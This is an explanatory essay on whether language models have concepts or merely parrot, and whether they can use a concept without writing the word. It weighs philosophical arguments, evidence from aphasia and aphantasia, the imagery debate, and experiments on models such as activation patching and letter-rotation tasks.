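# Words, concepts and parroting in language models

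## The question and how a language model works

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. These models power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn from collections of text that can contain trillions of words. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether the models have concepts and, if so, how words contribute to those concepts. A concept is roughly what lets someone treat many different things as the same kind of thing and draw conclusions about them.

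A language model that has learned only from text will continue the words "spiders have" with "eight legs". The answer is right, but the model has never seen a spider or a leg. Does it have the concept of a spider, or only a very good record of which words people use with "spider"? And does writing the word "spider" play any part in having the concept?

In an excerpt from *These Strange New Minds* (2025) published by Big Think, the cognitive neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield describes two routes to meaning. A learner on the "high road" picks up from language that "spider" goes with "web", while one on the "low road" sees a spider in its web. Most people use both, but a text-only model has only the high road. Summerfield concludes that any thinking it does must be very different from human thinking, which is a weaker claim than saying that it doesn't think at all.

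### From text to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. A concept can take one token or several to express, and some tokens, such as "appiness", don't express a concept.

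A forward pass is one run of the network over these numbers, from the input to a prediction of the next token. The network is a transformer, a stack of layers that each do arithmetic on the results of the layer before. It first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Missing Root* (Magnan and Kozlowski, 2026) used Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers and a vector of 2,048 numbers at each token position.

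Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. They change with every text, whereas the weights, which are set during training, stay the same while the model is in use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes how the activations change from layer to layer. At the first layer, the vector at a position encodes little more than which token is there. Each layer adds information, and by the last layer a single matrix multiplication can turn the vector into a prediction.

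Information moves between positions through attention. At each layer, the network computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one and adds information from each in proportion to its relevance. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and if "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal features. Likewise, the vector at "have" starts out the same in "spiders have" and "chairs have", and attention to the earlier word makes the two vectors different.

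The matrix multiplication at the last position gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. Token k, with score s_k, gets probability exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens j. The software then samples a token, taking either the most probable one or a random draw according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and starts another forward pass. The computation that made "eight" probable is therefore over by the time "eight" appears on the screen, so writing the token can affect later tokens but cannot have produced "eight" itself.

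Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought consists of ordinary tokens, but it differs from other output because models get extra training to write it. Keller and Eisenmann report that it improves performance on tasks involving logic and relations. Latent reasoning stays in the activations and never becomes text. Some researchers design models to reason this way. Quanta Magazine (2025) described one, Coconut, whose intermediate steps remain vectors. On one test, Coconut scored 97% and used about a third as many tokens as a version of the older model GPT-2 that wrote a chain of thought, which scored 77.5%.

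### Models that also take images

Many of the most powerful models now accept photographs as well as text. Software converts the photographs into tokens that enter the same sequence as the words. It may therefore be false to say that such a model has never seen a spider, at least if taking in photographs counts as seeing. Whether it has mental imagery, meaning the ability to picture something that is not in front of it, is a separate question.

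In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) argue that models that take images as input lack mental imagery. They tested GPT-5.2, a December 2025 model, on puzzles that show a stack of cubes and three alternatives, one of which cannot be a rotation of the original. The model solved 50% of the puzzles unaided and between 50% and 62.5% with a tool that drew the stacks and rotated them on request. People solve about 79%. Hayashi and Hirata call the deficit "functional aphantasia", after the psychologists' term for a lack of mental imagery, and stress that this is a metaphor. The puzzles test little besides rotation, and a model could fail all of them and still tell spiders from beetles, so the results are some evidence about imagery but little about concepts.

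### The articulation argument

The articulation claim is the claim that a language model has or uses a concept only by putting it into words. One argument for it starts from the missing images:

1. People can hold a concept in mind as an image.
2. A language model has no images.
3. The only other medium a language model has is the tokens it writes.
4. So a language model works with a concept only by writing it.

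Parts of this argument are easy to find in print. Magnan and Kozlowski write that standard models operate only over discrete words and so have to "guess geometry verbally". *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that current models cannot develop thoughts in "feature space", meaning internally and apart from their tokens. Summerfield accepts that text-only models "never think with pictures" but does not draw the argument's conclusion.

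Premises 1, 2 and 3 are all empirical. Premise 1 is true of most people. Scientific American's *Many people don't see mental images* estimates that 4% of people have weak or no mental imagery, and notes that they might still have a concept of what they can't picture. According to Magnan and Kozlowski, people who have had no imagery from birth perform mental rotation with normal accuracy. These findings are consistent with premise 1, which is only that people *can* use images. But much of the argument's appeal comes from the idea that without images only words remain, and people who lack imagery give some reason to doubt that.

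Premise 2 holds for a text-only model if "images" means pictures supplied from outside. Researchers have to measure whether training on text leaves anything picture-like in the activations, and Magnan and Kozlowski's own experiment bears on this. They taught Qwen3-1.7B to place outlines of objects in a two-dimensional space, using 2,840 nouns they had matched by hand to about fifty basic shapes such as discs, rods and crescents. The model then produced fitting outlines for nouns not on the list, including "croissant" and "umbrella". They conclude that information about shape was already latent in what the model had learned from words. That may be so, but the system finds an outline for a new noun largely by comparing it with the nouns on the list and blending the shapes of the closest matches. A croissant might therefore come out as a crescent simply because the word appears in similar contexts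 to words for other curved things.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which looks like its weakest premise because so much computation happens in the activations before any token appears. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a test in which Claude, the company's model, completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, yet the researchers found a pattern for it in the activations, and when they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer became 6. An open model, Qwen, also answers correctly without writing any reasoning first, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. A defender of the argument could reply that Claude may be working with unspoken words, since the researchers looked for patterns that dispose the model to say particular words.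 Even if that is right, the claim would no longer be about writing.

*Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* argues for the same premise in a different way. One of its reasons is that a standard model's state is deterministic, because the prompt and the tokens sampled so far fully determine it. This describes the design correctly, but it does not show that the work takes place in the tokens. The model still has to compute its state from the tokens, just as someone given two numbers still has to multiply them to get their product.

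Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require the assumption that working with a concept means having it present in some medium, as a picture or a word. That is a philosophical view about concepts, so no experiment on models can establish it. On a rival view, having a concept is an ability, and people keep their abilities even when they aren't thinking of anything in particular.

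### Source, aid or substance

"A model has its concepts through words" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model acquired its concepts by training on text. It can mean that words help the model use its concepts, as when a model does better after writing out its steps. Or it can mean that having a concept consists in producing the words, in which case a model that is not writing about spiders has no concept of a spider at that moment. The strong form of the articulation claim needs the third reading, but much of the evidence people offer for it supports one of the other two.

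In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) makes a case that concepts come from words. Rothschild observes that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language, and attributes this to how much detail language leaves out. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, while a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million, most of them spent on details that nobody needs. A machine can therefore learn far more about the world from text than from the same amount of video data. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence* (2026), people also get most of their knowledge beyond their own experience from language. But the source of a concept does not determine what using it involves. Someone who learned about spiders from a book can later count the legs of a creature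 in the bath without saying or writing a word.

The benefits of chain of thought are evidence that words aid thinking. Rothschild quotes Darwin's comment that a long train of thought needs words just as a long calculation needs figures. The comparison is good, and it also shows the limits of the evidence, since a bookkeeper who needs paper to multiply six-digit numbers still understands multiplication without it. Coconut's results suggest that written steps are not the only possible aid. They don't show where the ability to think comes from, since Coconut was itself a language model and learned from text.

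Rothschild cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett for the strongest reading: "Concepts are things in our world because we have language". Even here, "because" could mean that language brings concepts about, or that without language there is nothing for a concept to be. Claude's use of "spider" without writing it counts against the idea that having the concept consists in writing the word. It doesn't count against the other two readings, because Claude may have learned most of what it knows about spiders from text and may still need written steps for a longer problem.

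### The parroting question

Suppose the articulation claim is false, and something to do with spiders is active in a model before it writes. That something might still be only an association, a learned regularity about which words tend to occur together, and not a concept. "Spider", "eight" and "legs" occur together so often that a model can finish the sentence from the association alone. Parroting is producing fitting words from associations alone, without the concept they express. The parroting question is whether a model's right answers are ever more than this.

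Summerfield's answer relies on what he calls the Duck Test: if something swims and quacks like a duck, assume it probably is one. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who reviewed his book for the TLS (2025), thinks fluent language makes this test unreliable. Many users of Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, believed that it understood them deeply, although it only filled in templates such as "Tell me more about X". Mitchell also points out that it would be odd to say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any living person. The library is not quite a fair comparison, since it cannot answer a question that none of its books has answered.

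In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss an extreme case of parroting, the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", a machine that converses by looking up stored replies in a giant database. Language models do memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Millière and Buckner also warn against assuming that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Both points are sound, but a sceptic can accept them, since a system could also generate new sentences from associations alone.

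Part of the problem is how broadly to define "association". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, gave models text in which nonsense strings had replaced most or all of the content words. The models turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". A remembered link between "zawk" and "chair" cannot explain this, because the string is random. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas still describe it as pattern-matching on the structure of the text. If such abstract regularities count as associations, then the claim that a model "only has associations" is no longer very informative.

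There are four usual marks of having a concept. Someone who has the concept of a spider can sort cases, counting a tarantula as a spider but not a crab. They can draw inferences, such as expecting an unfamiliar animal to have eight legs when told it is a spider. They can combine the concept with others in new ways, and so understand a story about a spider that runs a post office. Finally, their thoughts about spiders refer to the animals themselves, not to the word "spider" or the words around it. This last mark is the hardest for a text-only model to meet. Millière and Buckner compare such a model to someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more words.

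## Whether thought needs language: the arguments from philosophy and psychology

Long before language models existed, philosophers and psychologists argued about whether people could have concepts without language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, note that some theorists think all thought requires language. Others make weaker claims, that language makes some kinds of thinking easier or that it matters only while a child's mind is developing.

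For the articulation claim, it matters more whether a theory says that a thinker needs to have a language or that a thinker needs to put each thought into words. In chess, for comparison, someone has to learn the rules before planning a checkmate, but can then plan one without touching a piece. Most of the classic arguments are about having a language.

### Davidson on belief and error

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave perhaps the best-known argument that thought needs language in his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk". It runs roughly as follows:

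1. A creature can think only if it has beliefs.
2. A creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. A creature can have the concept of belief only if it interprets the speech of others.
4. So a creature can think only if it interprets the speech of others.

Premise 1 is fairly uncontroversial, since even hoping that the rain will stop requires some beliefs about rain. Davidson's reason for premise 2 is that believers must understand that they could be wrong. A broken thermostat registers the wrong temperature, but it doesn't understand the difference between a right and a wrong reading, so it has no beliefs about the temperature.

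Premise 3 is about where that grasp comes from. Suppose a neighbour points at a sheep and calls it a goat. The listener can conclude either that the neighbour uses "goat" to mean sheep, or that the neighbour uses the word in its usual sense and has mistaken the sheep for a goat. Davidson thought that we use the idea of a belief that can differ from the facts to make choices like this one, and that a creature that never had to make them could not acquire the idea.

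*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* notes that Davidson usually asks how an interpreter would see belief. This method is good for explaining how one person can work out what another believes, but it is less clear that it shows what someone needs in order to believe anything.

Premise 2 looks too demanding. Psychologists test for the concept of a false belief by moving an object while someone is out of the room and then asking a child where that person will look for it. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, mentions that some children under four point to the new location, as if the person already knew about the move. If having the concept of belief requires passing this test, premise 2 implies that those children have no beliefs at all, which is hard to accept. A defender of Davidson could say that a simpler grasp of error is enough, such as being surprised to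 find a box empty. But dogs also seem surprised by empty bowls, and they don't interpret speech in Davidson's sense, so weakening premise 2 in this way makes premise 3 harder to accept.

### Vygotsky and Dennett on what words add

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky reached a more moderate view by watching children. In *Thought and Language* (1934), he argued that thought and speech begin separately. Apes solve problems with tools but don't talk, and babies babble before they can solve many problems. At about age two, thought and speech meet, and children begin to think with words.

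Young children often talk to themselves while they play. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that this talk does little for the child and dies out with age. Vygotsky and his colleagues put obstacles in children's way, for instance by leaving a child who wanted to draw without the right pencil, and found that the children talked to themselves almost twice as much. Vygotsky concluded that the talk helps children plan, and that instead of disappearing it turns into silent inner speech, which leaves out most of what a full sentence would contain. The experiment fits this account, but the children may have talked more simply because they were frustrated. Vygotsky also allowed that some thinking, such as working out how to use a tool, never becomes verbal.

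Daniel Dennett thought that language changes a mind much more radically. In a 1996 passage that Rothschild quotes, he speculated that minds with and without language may be so different that "calling them both minds is a mistake". He argued that once people have attached a word to something they have experienced, the word itself is an object they can compare with others, sort and think about. A polar bear copes with snow far better than a lion would, but in Dennett's view the bear cannot think about snow in general because it has no label for it.

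Rothschild is not sure why only words could play this role, since a mind might compare and sort other internal representations just as well. The polar bear also shows some of the usual signs of having a concept of snow, because it can tell snow from water and anticipate how snow will behave underfoot. So Dennett and his critics disagree partly about minds and partly about how strict the standard for having a concept should be.

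### Fodor on learning a first word

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that thought has to come before language. On Fodor's account, a child learns the word "spider" by guessing what it applies to, perhaps "small animals with eight legs", and checking the guess against what people call spiders. The child can make that guess only if they can already represent animals, legs and the number eight. If they did so in another language that they had learned, we would have to explain how they learned that one. Fodor concluded that people are born with a medium for thinking, which is not English or any other language that people speak. He called it the language of thought. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compare it to the machine language of a computer.

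If Fodor is right, nobody can learn a word for something they could not already represent, at least by combining simpler concepts. This is hard to believe for a word like "carburettor", which has no obvious definition in terms of shapes and colours. The weak point in his argument seems to be the assumption that learning always means testing guesses. People can learn to ride a bicycle through practice, without forming and confirming a hypothesis about balance.

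Rothschild thinks that language models refute Fodor, because they learn to reason in natural language without first having a language of thought. A defender of Fodor could correctly reply that a model starts with a medium, namely its vectors. But the weights that produce those vectors are random before training, and nothing in them resembles words or grammar. The reply therefore defends the claim that learning a language requires some medium, but not the claim that the medium must be an innate language. Even the weaker claim is awkward for anyone who thinks that concepts begin with words, since something has to process the first words before they can mean anything to the learner.

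### Infants, animals and children without language

Infants and animals are the obvious counterexamples to Davidson. Fedorenko and colleagues list infants who don't yet speak, apes and monkeys, crows and their relatives, elephants, and octopuses and their relatives as creatures that draw inferences and solve problems, apparently without language. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, adds mice, which work out how to move their bodies and handle objects to get what they want. Davidson knew that animals behave cleverly, and thought people could usefully describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs even if the animals had none. More examples of clever behaviour are therefore unlikely to settle the matter, but they make premise 2 harder to defend, because Davidson has to explain all of them without appealing to beliefs.

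The evidence on logic is more mixed. A typical test is whether an infant who knows that a toy is in one of two cups, and sees that the first is empty, will infer that it is in the other. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* that some researchers report that infants who don't yet talk can reason this way, but others found failures in children as old as two and a half. These failures could mean that children have to learn "or" from language, but they could also mean that small children find it hard to keep track of a complicated task.

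Some deaf children grow up with hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and may have little or no contact with language for years. Fedorenko and colleagues report that people with this history can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and put together chains of causes, although some of these abilities develop late. But in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten cite studies in which deaf children without a conventional sign language struggled to reason about space and other people's minds. The difficulty with other minds is roughly what Davidson's premise 3 would predict, but Lupyan and his co-authors suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people mostly learn what others are thinking by being told.

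### What people with severe aphasia can do

Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can barely produce or understand sentences. According to the McGovern Institute's *Can we think without language* (2019), some of them play chess, and the composer Vissarion Shebalin continued to write music after a stroke.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from one man, S.A., a retired police officer who lost most of his language at 45 after an infection inside his skull. When he heard "the man killed the lion" and had to choose between a picture of that and a picture of the lion killing the man, he did no better than chance. Yet Adams describes how S.A. could look at a picture of a car that had hit a tree and point to an alcoholic drink as the likely cause, rather than a helicopter or an axe. He scored at the 84th percentile on a test of arranging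 pictures into a sensible story. He could also usually indicate what another person would wrongly expect to find in a pillbox full of buttons, using cards that distinguished "think" from "really".

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested the arithmetic of S.A. and two other men, S.O. and P.R. They chose sums with the kind of structure that the men could no longer follow in sentences. For example, the order of the numbers matters in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, just as the order of "man" and "lion" matters in a sentence. All three men solved such sums, as well as sums with brackets inside brackets. According to Adams, P.R. could solve 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4).

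Kean and colleagues tested S.A. again at 78, along with a 50-year-old man, G.S. The men saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, which is within the normal range for people their age. On a standard test of completing shape patterns, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages. Both sets of puzzles involve forming an abstract idea and applying it to new cases. Michalowski reports in *Separating logic and language* that the patients could also convey the rules through gestures or sketches.

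These results show that adults can reason well with almost no grammar, but it is less clear whether they can reason without words. The three men in Varley and colleagues' study matched between 57 and 66 of 66 words to the right pictures, where guessing would give about 16. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment*, argue that patients like these may still have inner speech. Some of their own patients failed even simple matching of words to pictures, and those patients also reasoned poorly. Kean and colleagues rightly reply that a stroke can damage language areas and neighbouring reasoning areas together. A single patient who reasons well without any words would therefore be more informative than many who have lost both abilities, but the three men in Varley and colleagues' study still understood many words.

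The evidence is much stronger against the idea that people must *produce* a word to use a concept. P.R. could name only one of 60 pictures aloud and two in writing, but he matched all 66 written words to their pictures.

Brain scans of healthy people provide similar evidence. Kean and colleagues scanned 29 adults and found that the brain's language areas responded little or not at all to the extra demands of finding rules or judging harder arguments. They responded strongly to the written arguments themselves, as expected, since people had to read them. The result may not extend to every kind of thinking. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that understanding events without words engages the language areas, even though people can do it without those areas. Recognising what is happening in a picture is arguably closer to using everyday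 concepts than finding a rule for lists of numbers is.

None of this refutes Davidson, whose premise is about how anyone comes to have the concept of belief. Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning*, studied a patient, P.H., whose grammatical losses included embedded clauses such as the one in "she thinks that the box is empty". P.H. still did almost perfectly on basic tests of false belief, so an adult doesn't need that grammar to think about beliefs. But P.H. had understood other people's speech before the brain damage, and S.A. and the others had also all learned language as children.

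### Words as compact labels

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten accept that people can think without language, but argue that words make some concepts much easier to acquire and use. A word is a compact label for a distinction that earlier speakers found useful, so a child who learns the word gets the distinction without having to discover it. Number words are their clearest example. Hardly anyone could invent a system for counting exactly, but most children learn one easily. People without number words struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even when they live among people who count. Rothschild cites similar research suggesting that people need a counting system to grasp exact numbers above three, but not to grasp smaller ones or the idea that one group is larger than another.

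The aphasia studies support the idea that compact labels help people use exact numbers, but they suggest that the labels don't have to be words. Given a group of counters, S.O. and P.R. wrote the correct number word less than a fifth of the time, but both wrote the correct digit every time. P.R. could say a number word only by counting up from one, so he couldn't say "zero". Both men could calculate. An adult who has lost most number words can therefore use exact numbers with the help of another symbol, such as "9". The studies provide little evidence about children, who normally learn digits with the help of people who are talking to them.

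Lupyan and his co-authors also cite evidence that doesn't involve thinking about numbers. People learn a new category more easily if it has a name, and they get worse at learning rules when they have to use language for another task at the same time. Some people with aphasia have trouble seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Kean and colleagues doubt the studies that interfere with language, because the competing task often consists of repeating syllables or words. That occupies the brain areas for producing and hearing speech, and any equally difficult task might have impaired performance as much. This objection seems right for many of the studies, but it doesn't explain why names help people learn categories.

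Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten also argue that a skill can end up in its own part of the brain and still have shaped the other parts while a person was learning. Brain scans are therefore good evidence about what adults use when they solve a puzzle, but not about how they became able to solve it.

### Do language models support Dennett?

Rothschild argues that language models are evidence for Dennett's view that adding language transforms a mind. If only systems trained on language reason well across many subjects, Rothschild thinks this is because language makes general inference computationally tractable, meaning feasible with a realistic amount of data and time. A system that predicts the next frame of a video has to choose among vastly more possibilities than one that predicts the next word. Words also already sort much of what they describe into objects, people and events. The message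 about the stolen bicycle picks out a bicycle, an owner and a theft, whereas a system watching video of the theft would have to find all three among the pixels.

Rothschild points out that a large neural network is already flexible enough to capture nearly any pattern. On this account, without language it lacks a practical way to find the patterns that matter. This differs from the more familiar idea that language helps because it can express almost anything.

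Rothschild also describes what would prove the claim wrong, such as a system trained only on video that continues scenes in a way that shows a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims, or a program that learns new video games as quickly as people do. Rothschild wrote the argument in 2024 and added in May 2026 that newer systems, including ones that learn from video, would probably not change it much.

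The argument has a gap, because text differs from video in content as well as in format. Text contains what its writers and earlier generations had worked out. Language models may reason well because they have had access to this knowledge, not because it came in sentences. Rothschild partly concedes this, saying that models benefit from large amounts of information in linguistic form and not from language alone. Lupyan and his co-authors propose comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. That test would be useful, but it would separate format from content only if the other data carried the same information.

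Learning from language is also different from thinking in it. Rothschild describes natural language as a medium of thought, but the argument is mostly about what a system learns from. A model may learn from words how to divide the world into bicycles and thefts, which is the hard part, but make its inferences in its vectors. In that case, Rothschild's explanation of why models succeed would still be correct, but it would not support the claim that they can use a concept only by writing it.

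By contrast, Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues that people and animals start out able to build models of the world and choose actions by simulating what would happen, and that language later extends this ability. His evidence includes a program that runs a rough physical simulation many times to predict whether a tower of blocks will fall. Its predictions closely match people's judgments, although nobody trained it on falling towers. In a later study, Tenenbaum and colleagues gave people only verbal descriptions of red and yellow blocks on a table and asked whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into a simulation, and the results matched people's judgments almost as well as in the original study with pictures.

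This shows that one can model a person's reasoning about blocks using language only for translation. It doesn't show that the brain works this way, and Tenenbaum acknowledges that researchers wrote some of the simulation code themselves. It also doesn't meet Rothschild's challenge, because the block program reasons about one subject and the more general systems Tenenbaum describes contain a language model. His complaints about language models are weaker still, since they rest on results from December 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5.2 scoring below 75% on a maths contest for eight- to ten-year-olds. The argument from mice and infants is the better one against Dennett, but Rothschild agrees that animals and infants reason without language, and claims only that language makes reasoning across many subjects far easier. Tenenbaum calls language a medium of thought for planning and problem solving,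 so he and Rothschild disagree mainly about which ability comes first.

### Having a language and uttering a thought

In his 1982 essay "Rational Animals", Davidson rejected the idea that each thought needs its own sentence and claimed only that a creature without a language cannot think. Dennett's labels are likewise something that a person learns and then has available, and Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom similarly tie concepts to the inferences that a speaker has mastered. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten say that the effects of words on thought don't mean that the medium of thought is linguistic.

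A few theories do give words a part in thinking. Vygotsky's verbal thought uses inner speech, and Rothschild describes a view that people need natural language to combine ideas from different areas, such as colour and location. If that is right, people who lose their language should also lose the ability to make such combinations. Fedorenko and colleagues think the aphasia cases count against this view, though the patients still had some words, which leaves some doubt. Even these theories don't require anyone to speak or write, since inner speech is silent. In a language model, the counterpart of inner speech could be the words it writes before answering or something in its activations.

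A trained language model has learned from an enormous amount of language before it writes anything in a conversation. Davidson might deny that it interprets anyone, and so deny that it thinks. But whether it interprets anyone doesn't depend on whether it has first written the word "spider".

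## Whether a model without mental images must think in words

The argument that a language model can use a concept only by writing it assumes that a thinker without mental pictures must think in words. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people's mental images are really pictures, but neither side thought that the alternative to a picture was a spoken or written sentence.

### Pictures or descriptions

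The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* gives the example of being asked what shape a beagle's ears are, which most people answer by picturing a beagle. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that such an image is like a picture, because its parts correspond to parts of the dog and keep roughly the same spatial arrangement. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that it is more like a description, a structure of symbols in the mind that records how the ears look but has no ear-shaped part.

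Much of the evidence for mental pictures came from timing. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same block figure in different positions. *On Picturing a Candle*, a history of imagery research, recounts that the time people took rose linearly with the angle between the figures, as if they were mentally turning one figure at a steady speed. Kosslyn had people memorise a map and then shift their attention from one place on it to another. Their response times rose with the distance between the places, according to the encyclopedia entry *Imagery, Mental*. If people had only consulted a list of facts about the map, distance should not have mattered.

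Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, explains these results by what people know. Everyone knows that turning an object further takes longer, so people take longer when they imagine a longer turn. He compares this to a box that sends out long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a pair of long-short pulses. This pattern comes from English spelling rather than the box's wiring, because the box is sending English words in Morse code, and English spelling puts "i" before "e" except after "c". In the same way, the timing of mental rotation might reflect what people know about objects rather than the medium they think in.

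Pylyshyn also proposed a way to tell whether an effect comes from how imagery works or from what people know. If a change in someone's beliefs or aims can change the effect, it comes from what they know. An imagined baseball normally flies in a curve, but anyone can imagine it sailing off into the sky or jumping from one place to another. *Multidisciplinary Intersections on Artificial-Human Vividness* describes another of his points, that everything in a picture has a definite size and shape, whereas a mental image can leave such things open. People can picture a tiger quite clearly without knowing how many stripes it has.

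Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that this kind of knowledge doesn't fully explain the results, that evidence about the brain was crucial, and that it was unclear what theory Pylyshyn was offering. The last complaint seems fair. Pylyshyn called his view a "null hypothesis" and admitted that he didn't really believe imagery works just like other reasoning, only that nobody had yet said clearly how it differs. Pearson and Kosslyn (2015), in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*, concluded from later evidence that people can use picture-like representations as well as language-like ones. Even if they are right, a particular task may not require a picture-like one.

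Experiments on behaviour could not settle the dispute, for a reason that *The Body of Evidence* takes from the researcher Anderson. In Anderson's account, a person answering a question encodes what they see, transforms the result and turns it into a response. An experimenter who records only behaviour observes none of these steps directly. If a picture theory predicts certain answers and response times, a description theory can usually predict the same ones by assuming different steps.

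### People without mental images

Aphantasic people generally do as well as anyone else on rotation puzzles, which suggests that solving them doesn't require inspecting an inner picture. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* cites several studies in which aphantasic people were more accurate than others, though they often took longer. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes an experiment in which people compared things from memory, for instance whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Aphantasic people again answered as accurately as others, but they were slower except on questions about spatial layout.

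MX, a man of well above average intelligence, suddenly lost the ability to picture his wife's face or familiar scenes. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* compares his mental rotation with that of ten people of similar age and occupation. Their response times rose with the angle between the objects, as usual, while his rose between 0 and 40 degrees and then stayed almost flat up to 160 degrees. He was just as accurate as they were. MX said that he compared the angles between the objects by eye.

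MX's accuracy suggests that the task does not require imagery, which supports Pylyshyn, but MX's response times are hard for Pylyshyn to explain. MX presumably still knew that a longer turn takes longer. If that knowledge makes most people slow down, it should have slowed him down too. Pylyshyn could answer that MX wasn't imagining a turn, so the knowledge didn't affect his timing. But then Pylyshyn would have to say how imagining a turn differs from working out the answer in another way.

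*Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) notes that many aphantasic people report using words instead of images. Some researchers suspect that aphantasic people form images without being aware of them. Others distinguish imagery of objects, such as their colour and texture, from imagery of where things are, and think that many aphantasic people lack only the first kind. Ian Phillips argues in *Aphantasia Reimagined* (2026) that the label covers a range of deficits, each of which leaves other kinds of imagery intact. MX doesn't seem to describe using either a mental picture or a sentence. So even in people, a lack of mental pictures doesn't mean that all thinking must be in words.

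### An umbrella made of letters

McCarty and Morales used language models to test whether language alone is enough for a task that psychologists thought required mental images. They adapted the task from a 1989 study by Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah. In one item, people imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to its bottom centre. They then say what the result looks like.

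A D has a straight edge on the left and a curve on the right. A quarter turn to the left puts the straight edge at the bottom and the curve on top, forming a dome. The J hangs from the middle of the straight edge like a stick with a hook at the end, which makes the whole figure an umbrella. People who do this task usually say they see the umbrella, but this explanation uses only sentences. Anyone who can describe the letters and knows what an umbrella looks like could follow it without picturing anything.

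A model could also have read the answer somewhere, since the umbrella is a standard example in writing on imagery. McCarty and Morales therefore wrote 48 new items and added them to 12 that followed the original study. The objects to be named ranged from a ladder, among the easiest, to a computer mouse, among the hardest. The models and 100 people named the objects. McCarty and Morales and 376 other people rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each answer fitted the instructions.

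In the first version of the paper, people scored 54.7% of the maximum, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 67.0%. An answer that doesn't fit at all still gets 1 point out of 5, so someone who got everything wrong would score 20%. A score of 54.7% therefore doesn't mean that people solved over half the items.

The latest version, from 2026, adds newer models, uses a different statistical test and reports average scores out of 5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro now scores highest. In percentages, it scores 73% and people score 57%, so the margin has grown to 16 points.

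| Who or what answered | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.97 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3 with generated images | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 2.53 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly beat people, but the evidence is weaker for OpenAI's o3. McCarty and Morales count o3 among the models that beat people, although the p-value for that comparison is 0.0067, above their threshold of 0.0028. They set the threshold that low because they made 18 comparisons, and some of them could look significant by chance.

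People and models can also get similar scores by different methods. The conference abstract *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (McCarty and Morales, 2026) reports that people and models made radically different mistakes on a large proportion of the items. Models agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. People also said that they didn't know 54 times, and the models never did. One would expect these differences if most people were picturing the figure and the models were doing something else, though models and people differ in many other ways that could produce different mistakes.

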